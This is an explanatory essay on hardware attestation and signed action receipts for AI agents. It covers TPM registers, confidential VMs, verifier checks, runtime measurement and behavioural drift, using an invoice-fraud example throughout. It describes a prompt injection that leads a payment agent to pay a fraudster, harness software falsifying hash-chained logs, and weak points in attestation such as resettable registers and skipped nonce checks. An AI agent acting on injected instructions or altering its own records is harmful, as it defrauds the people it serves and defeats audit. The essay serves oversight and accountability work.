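# Hardware attestation and signed action receipts for AI agents: what they prove about behaviour and drift

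## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

In hardware attestation, a computer sends a remote party a report of the software it has loaded, signed with a key that a chip protects. An action receipt is a signed record that a program attempted a particular action, with details such as the time and the result. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would apply both to AI agents. Attestation would show which software an agent runs, and each of the agent's actions would leave a receipt that other people can check afterwards. An agent here is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools and act for someone over several steps. The operator runs the agent and often gets the model from another company, the model provider. Most of the cryptography in these proposals is old and well understood, but it is less clear what a successful check proves about how the agent behaved.

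### A forged invoice

Suppose a company runs an agent that reads supplier invoices and may pay any invoice under 5,000 euros without asking a person. A criminal sends the company an invoice with the name and logo of a regular supplier. The invoice names a new bank account and states in small print that the accounts staff have already confirmed the change. The agent pays 4,200 euros into that account. Three weeks later, the real supplier asks for its money.

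Several people now have different questions about the payment. The company's finance director asks which software was running that day. The vendor that built the agent suspects that somebody altered it after the vendor and the company approved it, and wants to know whether that happened. The bank asks what the agent paid, to whom and when. An insurer asks who authorised the payment. The company had given standing permission for small invoices, but no person ever approved this payee. The supplier, and eventually everyone else, asks whether paying was right.

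A single record of an agent's actions will not serve all its readers equally well. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes separate views of the record. Developers would get detailed trajectories and errors, auditors would get policy versions and overrides, and a person affected by an action would get only that action, its claimed basis, the responsible provider and the remedy.

### Prompt injection

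A language model produces text by continuing the text it has received. The program around it, usually called the harness, acts on some of that output. For example, when the model writes a request to pay, the harness sends the payment order. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the model, which consists of its architecture and weights (the numbers set during training), from the agent built on it. The agent also has a system prompt with its standing instructions, a set of tools, and credentials such as access keys. All of these can change while the model stays the same.

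The model in the invoice case receives both the company's instructions and the supplier's document as text, and it cannot reliably treat the first as orders and the second only as information. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions, or claims that work like instructions, in material the agent will read, and the model acts on them. The line of small print about the confirmed account is an example. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, traces the weakness to authority, because user requests, tool output and files all lead to actions taken with the user's full rights.

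Prompt injection can change what an agent does without changing its software. Otsuka and colleagues point out that during such an attack, the agent's access token is still correctly signed and the hash of its model still matches. An agent's behaviour can also vary without an attacker, since the same weights can produce different outputs from the same input. Knowing exactly what an agent consists of is therefore not enough to predict what it will do with the next invoice.

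### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the commonly used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files that share one. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a file's hash as a fingerprint that changes if the file does. The hash identifies the file but doesn't show how important a change is. Raising an agent's payment limit from 5,000 to 50,000 euros changes the hash of its settings file completely, and so does correcting a spelling mistake in the same file.

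A digital signature uses a pair of keys, one private and one public. The holder of the private key uses it to compute a signature from a message. Anyone with the public key can then check the signature against the message, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. A valid signature establishes that someone in control of the private key signed exactly this message, but not that the message is true. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) applies this to signed records of agent actions, where the signature shows that a key held by the agent's software produced the record, but not what that software was.

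### Chips that hold keys

A signature made with a private key kept in an ordinary file is weak evidence in a dispute, because an administrator or an intruder can copy the key and sign anything. The attestation proposals therefore put the key in hardware. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip that stores hashes of the software and data a machine loads, called measurements, and signs them with a key it protects. The signed report is called a quote.

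A trusted execution environment (TEE) goes further by running code in an isolated area of the hardware, shielded from the rest of the machine. It can also report what was loaded into it. Intel's SGX and TDX are examples. Otsuka and colleagues describe the shielding as designed to work even against the owner of the hardware. That matters in the invoice case because the machine may belong to the company whose conduct is in question.

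Neither device checks whether the code is well designed. A TEE will run a carelessly written payment agent as accurately as a careful one, and it will keep running the careful one correctly after a forged invoice has misled the model. Both devices also depend on a root of trust, usually a chip with its built-in key. All the other checks assume that the root of trust is trustworthy, and no further measurement confirms it.

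### Who vouches for whom

Remote attestation is the whole procedure by which a distant party checks such a report. Its standard vocabulary comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the roles. The RFC Editor announced it in *RFC 9334 on Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (January 2023). It is informational, not a standard, but it represents the consensus of the IETF community. The roles fit the invoice case as follows.

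| Role | What it does | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The server that runs the agent |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence under a stated policy and issues a result | A checking service that the bank trusts |
| Relying party | Uses the result to make a decision | The bank, deciding whether to accept the agent's payment orders |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to expect from an approved configuration | The vendor that built the agent |
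| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to measure and to sign | The manufacturer of the chip |

Suppose the bank requires attestation before it accepts an order. It sends the server a nonce, a fresh random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report. The server returns a quote that contains the nonce and the measurements. The bank forwards the quote to the verifier, which checks the signature using the manufacturer's endorsement (typically a certificate for the chip's key) and compares the measurements with the reference values. The bank then receives an attestation result and applies its own policy to it. Birkholz and colleagues call this the background-check model. In their passport model, the server fetches the result from the verifier itself and can present it to several relying parties. This saves work, but the server's state may have changed since the verifier checked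 it.

Each role is a point where someone has to be trusted. The endorser vouches for the parts that produce no evidence about themselves, which Birkholz and colleagues generally call roots of trust. A TPM chip collects nothing on its own and relies on another component to supply the values, so the bank has to trust that component as well as the chip.

Reference values depend on human judgement. RFC 9334 refers to systems in a good state "(for some value of "good")", and whoever approves a configuration decides what counts as good. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that a verifier must know what code a measurement represents. If the vendor keeps the agent's code secret, the bank can learn from a matching hash that the expected program ran, but not whether that program handles changed bank details sensibly.

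RFC 9334 also allows one party to fill several roles, which is convenient inside a single organisation but nearly useless between opponents. If the company supplies the reference values and also runs the verifier, the bank can learn only that the company's server matches the company's own list. Sokolov sees the value of the architecture in separating the party that appraises the measurements from both the machine under examination and the party that acts on the verdict.

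### What state was it in, and what did it do?

Even a perfect attestation would answer only part of what people ask about the 4,200 euros. Kamimura (2026) explains this most plainly in *On the Relationship Between Remote Attestation and Behavioral Evidence Recording*, an individual Internet-Draft that is still in progress and has no IETF endorsement. Kamimura distinguishes attestation, which addresses whether a system is in a trustworthy state, from records of behaviour, which address what the system did. Neither answer implies the other. A server can pass attestation at nine o'clock and make a strange payment at ten, or keep a full record of its payments while running software that nobody approved. Kamimura belongs to an organisation with its own logging protocol, which might be a reason for caution if the draft claimed much for combining attestation with behaviour records. But the draft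 defines no cryptographic link between them and warns readers not to assume one.

Questions about state include which software ran and whether it had changed since approval. Questions about action include what the agent paid, when it paid, and who authorised the payment, provided that the record ties the permission to that amount and payee. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) gives a strict definition of what a record of action should achieve. For every action of a designated kind, the record has to bind together the agent's identity, the inputs and outputs seen at the time, and the action's place in the sequence. Afterwards nobody, including the operator, should be able to deny or alter any of these without a verifier detecting it and locating the altered entry.

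Neither heading covers whether paying was right. Answering that requires a standard of proper conduct and the knowledge that the supplier never sent the invoice. Some research tries to move attestation in this direction. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, a system that attests whether an agent's observed actions satisfy constraints derived from its authorised job. AEGIS could catch an agent that began to copy customer files. Whether it would catch the invoice payment would depend largely on how someone wrote the constraint, since the company had authorised the agent to pay a supplier's invoice of 4,200 euros.

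### Why the operator's own log does not settle a dispute

The company will have a log, and reading it is sensible if the company only wants to repair its own system. The log is harder to rely on when the company blames the vendor and the vendor replies that somebody at the company had loosened the settings. Sokolov writes that "the witness is also the suspect," because the log now comes from one side of the dispute.

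Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, distinguishes two ways such a log can go wrong. A compromised or faulty agent can leave out, alter or invent entries, because the same code that misbehaves also writes the log. An operator with something to hide can also rewrite the entries before anyone else receives them. *Ring-0 by Default* illustrates the first problem. It notes that agents keep their transcripts in files their own tools can modify, and all three command-line agents it examined accepted a forged record as a user message when they resumed a session.

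Sealing the log does not solve this. The usual seal is a hash chain, in which each record contains the hash of the one before, so a later edit breaks every link after it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, had a coding agent's harness keep its log in a hash chain, then made the harness write false entries as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the false entries after the harness wrote them. A second record, kept outside the harness, revealed the falsification in all 28.

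The same researchers looked at sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Language models read the frameworks for that survey, and the human re-checking did not cover this property, so the exact count may be off, though a second model from another vendor also found none. Their outside record assumes that the operator is honest, which is the point in dispute between the company and the vendor. They had to use the model provider's copies to guard against an operator who rewrites both records, and in their test those copies matched on all 708 calls.

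Zhao gives the general argument, which can be illustrated with two possible histories of the same day. In the first, the agent did only what the company's policy allows. In the second, it also made a forbidden payment, which the company's software left out of the log. The two logs are identical, so any rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict for both, and a verdict of "complied" would be false in the second history. A careful rule can only answer that the matter is undecidable. The log is still useful, because Zhao assumes a party that may omit its own actions but does not invent them. Under that assumption, an entry that counts against the company is good evidence, but the absence of such an entry is not evidence that the company complied.

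Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events, from December 2027 for the first group of uses. But as Zhao observes, the article does not specify which records would settle a given claim, or who should write them.

Figuera proposes an old remedy, which is to have the record written by someone who was present and is independent of the party under scrutiny. In the invoice case, the bank already does this for part of what happened. Its books show that 4,200 euros left for a particular account at a particular time, and the company cannot edit them. But they contain nothing about the software that sent the order, the small print it had processed, or the settings in force that day.

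## How hardware measures an agent and signs the result

The bank cannot see what software sent the payment order, but the company's server can produce evidence about it. Starting at power-on, the server hashes each piece of software before running it, and a chip later signs the accumulated result.

### From power-on to a quote

On a server with a TPM, a small piece of firmware runs first. Nothing runs before it that could measure it, so anyone relying on the result has to trust it. It hashes the next piece of firmware and sends the hash to the TPM before handing over control. That piece does the same for the boot loader, which does the same for the kernel, the core of the operating system.

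The TPM keeps these hashes, or digests, in Platform Configuration Registers, of which a typical chip has 24. In the layout given in TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, which documents an open-source firmware, registers 0 to 7 belong to the firmware and 8 to 15 to the operating system. A program cannot write a value of its choice into these registers. It can only extend them, by the following rule:

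new register = H(old register || digest)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and the two bars mean the TPM joins the old value and the new digest end to end before hashing them. According to Microsoft's *PCR banks on TPM 2.0 devices*, the only way to reset the first 16 registers is to reset the TPM, which normally means restarting the machine.

Suppose a register starts at zero, a boot loader has digest a, and a kernel has digest b. Loading the boot loader and then the kernel gives H(H(0 || a) || b). The reverse order gives a different value, H(H(0 || b) || a). In a toy version with small numbers, each step multiplies the old value by 7, adds the digest, and keeps the last two digits. If a is 12 and b is 35, the boot loader takes the register from 0 to 12, and the kernel takes it to 19, because 7 × 12 + 35 = 119. In the reverse order, the register goes to 35 and then to 57. The order is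 worth recording because a program that runs early can interfere with everything that runs after it.

Suppose an intruder has replaced the kernel with a program whose digest is 40. The boot loader measures the program before running it, so the register moves from 12 to 24. Once running, the program can extend the register again, but it must reach 19 to pass as the real kernel. Under the toy rule, it can easily do this by submitting a digest of 51, since 7 × 24 + 51 = 219. With SHA-256, nobody knows how to find a digest that leads to a chosen result without trying around 2^256 possibilities. *Platform Configuration Registers*, a chapter of Arthur and Challener's handbook on TPMs, gives this one-way property as the reason that measurements cannot be removed. The intruder can restart the machine to clear the register, but then the boot loader measures the false kernel again.

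Some registers lack this protection. TianoCore lists register 16 for debugging and 23 for applications, and software can reset both without a restart. If a vendor records an agent in register 23 because it is unused, an intruder can erase the entry.

A single register can combine the digests of dozens of components, and nobody can recover them from the final value. The server therefore keeps an event log that lists each digest in order, and sends it to the bank along with the quote. The log needs no protection because a verifier recomputes the register values from it and compares them with the values the TPM has signed. If someone has edited the log, the values will not match.

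### Confidential virtual machines and GPUs

Many companies would run the payment agent in a rented virtual machine, where the cloud provider's software runs beneath their own. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP are TEEs that protect a whole virtual machine from that software. Both begin with a launch measurement, a hash of the virtual machine's initial memory.

In TDX, the provider's hypervisor (the program that creates virtual machines) loads the initial memory while Intel's module hashes it. Intel's specification of September 2025 calls the result MRTD, a SHA-384 value accumulated while the machine is being built. The hypervisor then finalises it, and as enclaive's *Attestation Report* explains, nobody can extend it afterwards. With KVM, the usual Linux hypervisor, the code in this measurement is the virtual firmware, so MRTD does not cover the kernel or the agent. Software inside the virtual machine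 can record these in four run-time registers, which start at zero and follow the same extension rule as a TPM's.

AMD's SEV-SNP can also check a machine before it starts. The customer can supply a signed block with the expected measurement and a policy, and the firmware refuses to start the machine if either is wrong. The launch measurement omits at least one thing, the contents of a memory page that lists the processor's features, according to *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation* in the Linux kernel documentation. AMD's firmware checks that page against its own rules, but this helps only if the kernel uses the checked page at every stage of booting.

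SEV-SNP has no counterpart to the four run-time registers, so providers usually add a virtual TPM, software that imitates the chip. Microsoft's Azure does this for TDX machines too. According to Intel's *Trust Domain Integrity Overview* (2025), the TDX quote on Azure contains the virtual TPM's key, and the virtual TPM then signs the kernel measurements. A bank that accepts the kernel measurement therefore relies on Microsoft's software as well as Intel's hardware.

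Amazon's Nitro Enclaves measure more of the application by default. A developer packs the kernel and the program into one image file, and the Nitro hypervisor hashes the image when it starts the enclave. If the agent's code is in the image, the measurement covers it. But Amazon designs the hardware, runs the host and holds the root key, so the bank has no separate chip maker to rely on.

A large model also needs a GPU, and the processor's measurement does not cover the GPU's firmware. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode in which the GPU signs a report on its own firmware and settings with a key built in at manufacture. That report does not cover the weights that the server later copies into the GPU's memory. *Intel profile* (2025), an individual Internet-Draft still in progress and without IETF endorsement, describes the general case of a platform with several roots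 of trust, each of which can produce separate evidence. The verifier then has to establish that the pieces of evidence belong together. Otherwise the company could present a good report from a GPU that its agent never used.

| Technology | What the built-in measurement covers | Can software add measurements later? | Who holds the root key |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM | Firmware and the boot sequence | Yes | The TPM's manufacturer |
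| Intel TDX | Initial memory, often only the virtual firmware | Yes, in four registers | Intel |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Initial memory | Only with an addition such as a virtual TPM | AMD |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | The whole enclave image | Yes, in spare registers | Amazon |
| NVIDIA GPU | The GPU's firmware and settings | No | NVIDIA |

### The verifier's checks

The verifier now has the quote, the certificates and the event log. It runs five checks and rejects the attestation if any of them fails.

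1. Certificate chain. The verifier confirms that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. For SEV-SNP, Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* gives the chain as AMD's root certificate, an intermediate certificate, and the key of the individual chip. The verifier must already have the root certificate from a source it trusts, since a forger could otherwise supply a complete chain of their own.
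2. Signature. The verifier checks the chip's signature over the report.
3. Nonce. The verifier looks for the fresh number it sent. In SEV-SNP the report has a field for data from the virtual machine, and Edgeless Systems fills it with a hash of the nonce and of the key that secures the connection. The second part stops the company from relaying a report that came from a different machine.
4. Firmware version. An old version may have known holes. AMD derives the chip's signing key from a secret in the chip and the version numbers of its firmware, so, as enclaive points out, a valid signature confirms the version too. In TDX, a loader checks the signature on Intel's module and stores the module's version in hardware registers. The verifier still has to decide which versions it will accept.
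5. Reference values. The verifier recomputes the registers from the event log and compares the measurements with the approved ones.

Sokolov tried several of these checks on a software emulation of a TPM, with one register set aside for the model. A fresh quote from the approved state passed. An old quote failed the nonce check. When he put a different digest in the model's register, the signature was still valid but the reference comparison failed. The procedure can therefore distinguish a stale quote from a changed model. Because the TPM was emulated, the experiment did not test the security of real hardware. It also left out the certificate chain and used a made-up digest instead of one computed from a real model file.

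Skipping a check is easy. For example, the commands in Intel's overview for a TDX machine on Google's cloud include an option named "no-verifier-nonce". The version check can also go out of date, because the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* describes how a host can update the TDX module while it is running.

The reference values take the most work. Intel notes that Google publishes values for its virtual firmware, but that cloud providers don't supply kernel measurements, so customers have to collect them by hand from a machine they believe is uncompromised. If that machine was already compromised, the verifier will keep approving the compromise. Intel also allows a policy without any kernel measurement, and its sample policy requires only known firmware and enabled secure boot. Secure boot checks that someone with an accepted key signed the kernel, so many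 different kernels pass. The sample policy would give the same verdict whether the invoice agent's payment limit was 5,000 euros or 5 million.

The bank doesn't usually study the register values itself. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the IETF's attestation working group and not yet a standard, describes a scheme in which the bank would get a short list of conclusions. The verifier can rate up to eight aspects of a machine as affirming, warning or contraindicated, or give no rating. For executables, one affirming code means that only approved programs loaded during boot, while another means that only approved programs, scripts and other objects loaded during and after boot. A bank whose policy accepts any affirming result loses that distinction, which matters because an agent starts after boot.

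The scheme also rates the data a machine takes from elsewhere. The rating is affirming only if all essential data comes from other machines that have themselves passed attestation. An invoice e-mailed from an unattested sender would produce a warning, whether it was the forged invoice or a genuine one from a supplier without attested hardware. The bank would have to ignore the warning or refuse nearly all the agent's payments.

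Voit and colleagues don't require the verifier to prove how it reached a conclusion, only to publish the kinds of evaluation it performs. The bank avoids the technical work but has to trust the verifier's judgement.

### Which parts of the agent the measurement covers

Measuring the firmware and kernel identifies the machine the agent runs on. The components that determine how the agent handles an invoice are loaded later, and the server measures them only if someone sets it up to do so.

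| Part of the agent | Measured by default? | What it takes to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Inference code, which runs the model | In a Nitro image, yes; in an ordinary virtual machine, often not | Put it in a read-only disk image whose hash the boot process records |
| Weights | Usually not | Hash the files as they load, or encrypt them and release the key only to approved software |
| System prompt | Only if it is in the measured image | Have the harness hash the exact text before its first use |
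| Tool list | Only if it is in the measured image | Hash each tool's name, description and parameters |
| Policy, such as the payment limit | Only if it is in the measured image | Hash the file and refuse to start if it differs from the approved one |
| Memory kept between sessions | No | Log a hash at each change |

Model weights are hard to measure mainly because of their size. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, and hashing it at one gigabyte per second adds more than two minutes to every start. Engineers can shorten the wait by hashing blocks in parallel and combining the results. Sokolov describes measuring the model as an engineering commitment that not all deployments make today. The hash covers the file as the server read it. To have grounds for thinking that the same weights reached the GPU, the verifier also needs the GPU's report and a protected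 link between the processor and the GPU. If the agent uses a model hosted remotely by a provider, the company's quote does not cover the weights.

The other method is to control who can decrypt the weights. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (September 2026) describes a proposed format, the Weight Custody Manifest, which identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements of the software that may serve them. A key service sends that software a single-use challenge, and the software returns attestation evidence. If the evidence passes, the service encrypts the model's key so that only that instance of the software can read it. In a demonstration, the service released a placeholder key for the approved measurement and withheld it for a changed one. The demonstration used synthetic evidence and no actual weights, so it tested the decision rule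 but not the hardware.

The format protects the provider's weights from theft, but the bank wants to know that the agent used these weights and no others. Releasing the key shows that approved software could have loaded the approved model. To rule out a second, unencrypted model on the same server, the software would have to reject every other file, and someone would have to read its code to confirm that it does. Similarly, the Agentic AI Foundation points out that if the approved software has a function that exports the weights, attestation will not remove it.

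The system prompt and the policy are small files that take no noticeable time to hash, but agreeing on what to hash is harder. If the harness inserts today's date into the prompt, the hash changes every day and no fixed reference value will match. The harness can instead hash the template and log the inserted text separately. For settings that stay fixed, TDX has a field that the Linux kernel documentation describes as 48 bytes of unchangeable storage, typically for identifying the owner's configuration of a workload. A SHA-384 hash is exactly 48 bytes long, so the vendor could store the hash of the approved payment policy there. The harness would still have to compare this hash with the hash of the policy file it loads, because the hardware does not open the file.

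Tools often run on other machines. A tool server may send the agent its list of tools at the start of each session, and the descriptions in that list become part of the model's input. The harness can hash the list to detect a changed description, but this would not detect a change in the program behind an unchanged description. Detecting that requires an attestation from the tool server itself.

An agent's memory changes with every task, so no one can approve a value for it in advance. TianoCore's rules for firmware exclude changeable data such as clocks and boot counts from the registers. If there is a dispute, a logged hash of the memory can still confirm that the file the company hands over is the one the agent loaded that day.

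All these additions depend on software reporting accurately. A register accepts any digest that a sufficiently privileged program submits, and the label "system prompt" in the event log is only that program's description. The entry is useful as evidence if an earlier measurement identifies the harness and someone has checked that this harness hashes the same text it gives to the model.

### The gap between loading and acting

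Even when every part is measured, the result describes what the server loaded, and the payment happens later. This leaves a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, in which something can change after a system checks it but before the system relies on it. A small gap occurs if the harness hashes the prompt file, closes it, and reopens it to read it, because an intruder could replace the file in between. The harness can close this gap by reading the file once and hashing the copy it will use. The larger gap is between the quote and the payment order, and it grows the longer the bank relies on an old result.

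Intel's *Runtime Integrity Measurement and Attestation in a Trust Domain* notes that attestation mostly covers boot or launch, and proposes extending it with the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). IMA, part of the Linux kernel, hashes files before programs read or execute them. It adds each hash to a list and extends a TPM register with it. Intel changed the kernel to let IMA use a TDX run-time register instead, but cautions that this reference code may never become part of standard Linux. A second part of IMA can block a file from being opened if its hash is wrong.

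IMA's policy determines what it measures. One built-in policy covers every program that runs, every file mapped into memory as executable code, and every file that the administrator account reads. Suppose the payment agent is written in Python and runs under an ordinary account, as is good practice. IMA hashes the Python interpreter because it is a program. The agent's own modules are text files that the interpreter reads, so this policy misses them, along with the system prompt. Intel calls the built-in policies coarse-grained. To measure the modules and prompt, whoever deploys the agent would have to write a custom policy and load it early in the boot process. IMA is also part of the kernel, and the Linux kernel documentation notes that tools of this kind all assume the kernel was good to begin with, so measured boot has to come first.

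IMA produces the list, and Keylime, an open-source project, checks it repeatedly. Keylime requests new quotes from each machine, compares the list with an allowlist, and cuts off any machine that has loaded something unapproved. According to Intel, Keylime does not check whether a virtual machine is running in a TEE, so another service has to do that.

Repeated checks shorten the gap but don't close it. If Keylime checks once a minute, an unapproved script that starts two seconds after a check has 58 seconds to send payments. The next check will find the script, even if it has deleted itself, because its hash is still in the register. But the bank would learn that the machine had been compromised only after the money had gone. The bank could instead ask for a fresh quote with each payment order, which would add some delay. The Weight Custody Manifest similarly requires the software that serves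 the model to renew its authorisation at set intervals, or stop and erase its key.

IMA and Keylime check files. An attacker who exploits a memory error can make an approved program misbehave without changing its code or loading a new file, for instance by making it run existing instructions in an order its programmers never intended. Control-flow attestation can catch this attack. The device records the sequence of jumps and branches a program takes and signs a hash of it, and the verifier checks the hash against the sequences the program's design permits. Recording slows the program, and a large program has so many legitimate sequences that listing them is hard. An attack that changes only data, such as the account number in a payment order, may leave the sequence unchanged and so go undetected.

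The forged invoice is an attack of that last kind. The harness handles it the same way as a genuine invoice. It reads the document, calls the model, receives a request to pay, checks it against the 5,000-euro limit, and sends the order. When the server runs the model, it performs largely the same multiplications for any text of a given length, but on different numbers. A control-flow record of the 4,200-euro payment would therefore look like the record of any other payment that week.

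## Which kinds of drift change a measurement

The forged invoice changed what the agent did without changing anything the company's server had measured. Other causes do change the measurement, and some change it while leaving the agent's behaviour as it was. It helps to write the agent's next action as a draw from a probability distribution:

P(action | weights, code, configuration, memory, input, randomness)

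The code includes the harness and the software that runs the model. Configuration means the system prompt, the tool list, the payment policy, and settings such as whether the model reasons step by step before it answers. Memory means stored notes and the conversation so far. The input is the invoice and whatever the tools return. Randomness covers small rounding differences between runs and the random numbers the software uses to choose each word. With all six terms fixed, only one action is possible. In practice the randomness varies, so the agent might pay the same doubtful invoice in three runs out of ten and query it in the other seven.

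If the server hashes the weights, code and configuration as it loads them, a hardware measurement can fix all three, but it does not fix the other three terms. Behavioural drift is a change over time in what an agent does in comparable situations, measured against a stated baseline. The table lists the changes that can cause drift or look like it.

| What changes | Term | Does the company's measurement change? |
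|---|---|---|
| Somebody replaces the weights or the harness | Weights, code | Yes, if the server hashes them |
| Somebody edits the prompt, the tool list or the payment limit | Configuration | Yes, if the server hashes them |
| A provider changes a model that the agent calls over an API | Weights, code or configuration, but on the provider's machines | No |
| The agent stores new notes, or a conversation grows long | Memory | Only a logged hash, for which no approved value exists |
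| Suppliers, invoices or fraudsters change | Input | No |
| A random choice or a rounding step turns out differently | Randomness | No |

### Replaced weights and edited prompts

Attestation works well for detecting changes to an agent's weights or system prompt. Suppose the company's IT department replaces the payment model with a quantised copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits to reduce running costs. The new weight file has a different hash, so the next quote doesn't match the reference values. The same happens if somebody deletes the line in the system prompt that tells the agent to ask a person about new bank accounts.

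Changing a few lines of text can greatly change a model's answers. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) gave a small OpenAI model five tasks, including handling a suspicious payment, first with a description of itself as careful and then with one as quick and decisive. A second model scored how strongly the answers showed the decisive style. The average score rose from 2.0 to 7.0 when only the description changed.

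The model can also receive instructions that the company never wrote. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) records what developer tools send along with a user's question. By default, Anthropic's command-line client added a system prompt of 17,766 characters and declared 30 tools. An update to such a client can change the agent's instructions while the company's prompt file stays the same. The hash of the client's code would change, but a verifier that checked only the prompt file would miss the update.

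### A provider's change behind an API

The company's quote does not cover a remotely hosted model, so the provider can change the model's weights, hidden instructions or surrounding software without affecting the quote.

OpenAI can point some model names, such as gpt-5-chat-latest, at newer versions. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested this endpoint in 20-turn conversations where another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Graders marked each reply for harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and for helpful behaviour, such as suggesting outside help. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour reversed between two tests of the same endpoint two months apart.

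Providers present other names as fixed versions. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias* reports that Anthropic's documentation rules out updates to the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, but allows changes to the surrounding software, such as the router that distributes requests and the classifiers that screen them. The study put the same moral dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August, under one such ID and with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The measured effect of option order on the answers roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091, while the effect of asking about approval or opposition stayed at −0.273. The model also began to refuse two questions. The halving rests on 11 matched groups of questions, so its exact size is uncertain, and the study could not identify the mechanism. It concludes that fixing a model's weights does not fix its behaviour. If Anthropic's documentation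 is accurate, a hash of the weights would have matched on both dates.

A more dramatic result is harder to interpret. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a date-stamped version of OpenAI's GPT-4o as an evaluator. Its main statistic, a coupling coefficient, averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The study calls an unannounced model update the only plausible explanation. The researchers checked that the protocol and the endpoint were the same, but a fault in the test software could also produce exactly zero every time.

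Single cases do not show how common such changes are. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports lasting changes in eight of 53 inexpensive endpoints monitored daily for 23 days. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. The large providers may change their models more or less often than this, but they have problems too. Chauvin and colleagues note that infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

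### Memory and long conversations

An agent with a memory can change without anyone modifying its software. Suppose a finance employee mentions to the invoice agent that she hates waiting in queues, and the agent stores this. A month later, the bank's tool offers a quick or a full check of a new payee, and the agent chooses the quick one.

Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, measured this effect in eight models. In each of 105 professional tasks, they kept the instructions, tools and request the same and varied only the stored memories. They counted how many critical settings moved to a worse value than the model had chosen without memories. With neutral memories, the rate was 5% to 12%, depending on the model. With memories of an irrelevant personal trait, such as impatience or thrift, it was 38% to 83%.

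These are worst cases, because the researchers refined the tasks to produce as much drift as possible. Some of the effect came from wording that the memories shared with the tool's settings. When the researchers used memories written for other tasks, 85% of the effect remained in one model and 41% in another.

In a further stage of Tallam's experiment, the agent worked under the decisive description for a while and stored memories of users who rewarded speed. Tallam then restored the careful description but kept the memories. The score fell from 7.0 to 5.4 rather than to its original 2.0, so about two thirds of the shift remained ((5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68). A hash of the description would have matched the approved value again, even though much of the shift remained. The experiment used five tasks, one model family and another model as the judge, so it is weak evidence about the size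 of the effect, and it does not establish that the memories caused all of it.

An agent that repeatedly summarises its stored notes also loses details each time, according to *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026). "Phone the supplier before accepting a new account number" could become "take care with new accounts" and eventually disappear. The paper also describes agents that settle into a poor procedure because they keep repeating it.

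In a long conversation, an agent can go wrong even when no information has been lost. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) defines state drift as acting on an outdated version of a fact even though the current version is in the text the model receives. The invoice agent might read at nine o'clock that the company has suspended payments to a supplier, process forty other invoices, and pay that supplier at four. It is not always clear whether a failure counts as state drift. When two models from different families classified the failures, their agreement was only 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

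### Changed inputs

The mix of invoices changes over time, and this can look like drift in the agent. Suppose the agent pays 99% of domestic invoices and 80% of foreign ones without asking a person. When a tenth of the invoices are foreign, it pays 97.1% of all invoices without asking. If the company expands abroad and the foreign share rises to 40%, the overall figure falls to 91.4%. The agent treats each kind of invoice as before, so this is not behavioural drift in the sense used here. To find out whether the agent has changed, somebody has to give it the same invoices again.

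Results and behaviour can also change while the measurement stays the same. Criminals may find a wording that works and use it more often, so the company's losses rise from month to month although the agent hasn't changed. An agent can also alter its own inputs. *Agent Drift* (2026) suggests that small habits can grow because earlier outputs return to the agent through its memory or the conversation.

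### Telling drift from chance

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software usually picks one at random according to these probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software should always pick the most probable token.

Even then the results can vary, because computers round as they add and the order of addition affects the rounding. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away. Adding the two small numbers first gives 101. Chauvin and colleagues cite research that traces differences between runs to the number of requests a server processes together, which varies with how busy the server is.

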